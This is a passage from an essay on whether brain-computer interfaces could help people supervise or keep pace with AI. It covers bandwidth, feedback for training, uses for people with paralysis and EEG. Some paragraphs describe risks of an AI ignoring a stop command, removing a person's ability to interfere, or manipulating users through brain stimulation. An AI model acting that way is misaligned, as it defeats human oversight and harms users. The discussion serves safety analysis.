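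Reading speeds support this objection. People can take in only about 20 bits of text per second through an optic nerve that carries millions, so a new connection that delivered more data would run into the same limit on understanding. The objection applies less to output, because people have no output channel with a capacity comparable to the eye's. As niplav points out, Bostrom was asking whether brain interfaces could produce superintelligence, not whether they could help people make AI safer. An interface might help with safety without producing superintelligence.

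Serruya's proposal for people with brain damage illustrates the difference between a faster connection and a more capable brain. He describes a surgeon who lost much of his ability to speak, read and write when a stroke destroyed part of the left side of his brain. A speech implant can't decode activity from tissue that no longer exists, so Serruya proposes connecting the remaining brain to an external system that would do some of the missing processing. He wants to test simple versions with patients who already have electrodes in their brains for epilepsy surgery. The tests could show whether connecting separate brain areas is enough to restore a function, or whether the external system must also do processing of its own. The same test could be informative for healthy people, but an external system that did a large share of someone's thinking would come close to Bostrom's limiting case.

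One reply to these objections is that brain interfaces could provide richer feedback. Developers often train AI systems by having people choose the better of two answers. Reading two 200-word answers takes about 100 seconds at average speed, and the choice conveys at most one bit. If a decoder could also detect four reactions, such as surprise or distrust, each on a five-point scale, it could add as many as 9.3 bits, raising the maximum about tenfold without taking more of the reader's time.

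This is a more promising use than faster typing because it avoids the limit on deliberate output. But 9.3 bits is the maximum for a perfect decoder and independent reactions. Real signals would be noisier and would overlap. Readers could also rate the answers on four scales by clicking, which might add ten seconds to the 100 they spent reading. A brain interface would be worthwhile only if it detected something that people can't or won't report.

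Spare capacity can shorten delays, which could help people who steer a robot arm directly but would make little difference to someone who asks an AI system to write a report. Surgeons and drivers can already use a computer hands-free by speaking to it, so a brain interface would mainly help people who also need to communicate silently.

Matt Angle, whose company Paradromics is developing a high-capacity implant, accepts that people produce only 10 to 50 bits per second. He argues in *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI* that fast implants are still worth building because they could support the richness of the senses and full control of the body. These may be good reasons to want a fast implant, but they are different from keeping pace with AI.

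### Would people stay in control?

niplav's main objection is that even if a brain interface gave people more influence, it would do so only by a constant factor. If the interface made people twice as effective at supervising AI, the benefit would disappear once AI became twice as fast or capable. Raising human output from 13 to 50 bits per second would be a major achievement, but running four copies of a model instead of one would cancel the gain.

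That objection is strongest if people try to supervise everything AI does. They could instead set rules, check a sample and investigate anything suspicious, as auditors do with a company's accounts. An interface that made people twice as effective would then still be useful, because they could examine twice as many cases. The added margin of safety would shrink as AI output grows.

niplav also expects competition to work against people who merge with AI. As long as the AI is less capable than the person, it limits what the pair can do. Once the AI is more capable, the person becomes the bottleneck, and companies may do better with AI alone. A faster interface could delay that point, but people would still be under pressure to hand over more decisions.

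A more basic problem is that speed doesn't affect whether an AI system obeys. A stop command contains at most one bit, which anyone can send with a button. If the system doesn't obey that command, sending more instructions won't help. niplav adds that an AI whose goals conflict with a person's would have a reason to remove that person's ability to interfere. Merging with an AI could therefore be safe only if the AI already had acceptable goals or didn't pursue its goals single-mindedly.

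Some interfaces could make control harder. niplav argues that if an AI system could stimulate a person's brain as well as record from it, it might be able to manipulate the person directly. People have long experience of resisting persuasion in speech and writing, but none of resisting direct stimulation of their neurons. A device that only records would avoid this danger, though an AI system could still learn a lot about the user's psychology from the recordings. Current stimulation is much too crude for detailed manipulation, so the concern applies to the high-capacity, two-way interfaces that a full merge would require.

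Musk told Fridman that the cortex, which does the planning, is much smarter than the limbic system, which produces basic drives, yet spends most of its effort satisfying those drives. In his analogy, a more intelligent AI might similarly serve people, who would be its "source of will". The less intelligent part can stay in charge without thinking as fast as the smarter part or checking its work, because the smarter part is built to serve it. niplav doubts the comparison, since the limbic system and cortex are not rivals with separate goals. If it holds, though, it suggests that people's control would depend much more on AI systems' goals than on bandwidth.

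Musk has also put less weight on control in his recent statements. In July 2026, he predicted that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and that people would no longer be in control in ten, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). In October, he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that keeping people in control of everything would not be feasible once AI was vastly more intelligent. Huxiu's Chinese digest of the interview (2026) reports his view that such an AI might treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without ruling them. He wants developers to train AI to be truth-seeking and curious so that it finds humanity worth preserving, a plan that relies on the AI's motives. Faster communication might help people convey what they value, but Musk no longer seems to expect it to keep them in charge.

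Altman's argument also depends more on motives than on speed. He wanted people and AI to be "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". An implant wouldn't make the members care about each other, and if AI already cared about people, they could benefit without an implant.

If Musk is right that AI will surpass all of humanity by about 2031, high-bandwidth interfaces will probably also come into wide use too late to affect how that happens. Musk told Fridman that Neuralink might consider implants for healthy people once thousands of patients had used them for years with minimal risk. He also hopes to give people with paralysis faster communication than healthy people have. That could happen sooner but would affect relatively few people. Blania expects Merge Labs' work to take many years and involve a lot of scientific risk.

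A commenter on *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* accepts that the next generation of interfaces may come too late for AGI, but argues that they are still worth developing with alignment in mind because they draw mostly on different funding and expertise from other safety research. niplav is less convinced, and thinks work on understanding what happens inside AI models is probably a better use of effort. Researchers who make AI more capable could also use faster interfaces, so the interfaces wouldn't necessarily give safety research an advantage.

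### The gain for people with paralysis

The argument is much stronger for people who can't speak or use their hands. At 6.8 words per minute through an interpreter, T15 would need more than seven minutes to give an AI system a 50-word instruction, compared with less than one minute using his implant. For him, output was the bottleneck, and making it faster restored an ability that most people already have.

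AI also makes each word a brain interface user produces more valuable. Someone who can write only a short message can ask an AI system to draft a letter, book a journey or write a program. Noland Arbaugh told Vance that before he received his implant, he felt he drew on other people's resources and gave nothing back. AI that does long tasks from short instructions could change that for many people with severe disabilities. It could help them keep pace with other people, which is a more realistic goal than keeping pace with AI.

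### What EEG could contribute

EEG needs no surgery, so healthy people could use it much sooner than an implant. But it offers them little as a way of giving instructions. The example speller would take more than four minutes to enter 50 words, compared with about a minute on a keyboard and 19 seconds by speech. Serruya notes that EEG hasn't matched implants in restoring movement either, and suspects it may have a similar ceiling for recovering speech.

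AI could make EEG more useful to people who have no better option. If an AI system offered 40 likely instructions, the example speller could pick one in 0.8 seconds, plus the time needed to read the list. A single correct selection might start ten minutes of work. OpenAI expects AI to help interfaces interpret intent from "limited and noisy signals", which describes EEG well. But the less information the signal contains, the more the AI has to guess. Wrong guesses are more serious when the AI acts as an agent, because it could send money or delete a file rather than just produce a misleading message. The system should therefore show the user what it plans to do and wait for confirmation, which the user can give through an EEG speller in a second or two.

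EEG might also supply feedback on AI. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* lists several ways brain research might help with alignment, including extracting human knowledge and understanding how people form values. In a comment on it, a participant in a related workshop suggests simple EEG might be enough to detect disgust or fear. Developers could combine these signals from many people and use them to train AI. The comment compares this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's judgements guide the training of another. A crude human signal might be more trustworthy than a detailed judgement from a model that could share the trained model's faults.

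Each EEG reading would convey little information. If a decoder could tell with 70 percent accuracy whether someone liked or disliked an answer, and the two were equally common, each reading would convey 0.12 bits. A button that people pressed correctly 95 percent of the time would convey 0.71 bits, about six times as much. EEG would therefore make sense only where people wouldn't press a button, for example because they were busy or their reaction was too brief to notice. It would also have to do better than cheaper sensors. The same comment suggests that changes in the skin's electrical conductance, measured with a watch, might be enough.

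*Steering Transformer Attention with Human EEG*, a 2026 paper by Short and colleagues, uses a person's brain waves to change how much weight a running language model gives to different parts of its input. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety* cites it as evidence that EEG can improve a model's performance, and asks whether such systems would make AI safer or just give regulators more to oversee. If brain waves reveal which passage a reader finds important, the model could give that passage more weight without being told. This needs very few bits, but the reader could also highlight the passage with a mouse.

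An experiment could show whether EEG adds anything to these simpler methods. Researchers could record people's EEG and skin conductance while they read pairs of AI answers, then ask them to choose the better answer and rate both. They could train one model on the choices and ratings alone and another on the same data plus the EEG, and test which model's answers a new group of people preferred after checking them carefully. A third model, trained with skin conductance in place of EEG, would show whether EEG improved the answers more than skin conductance did.
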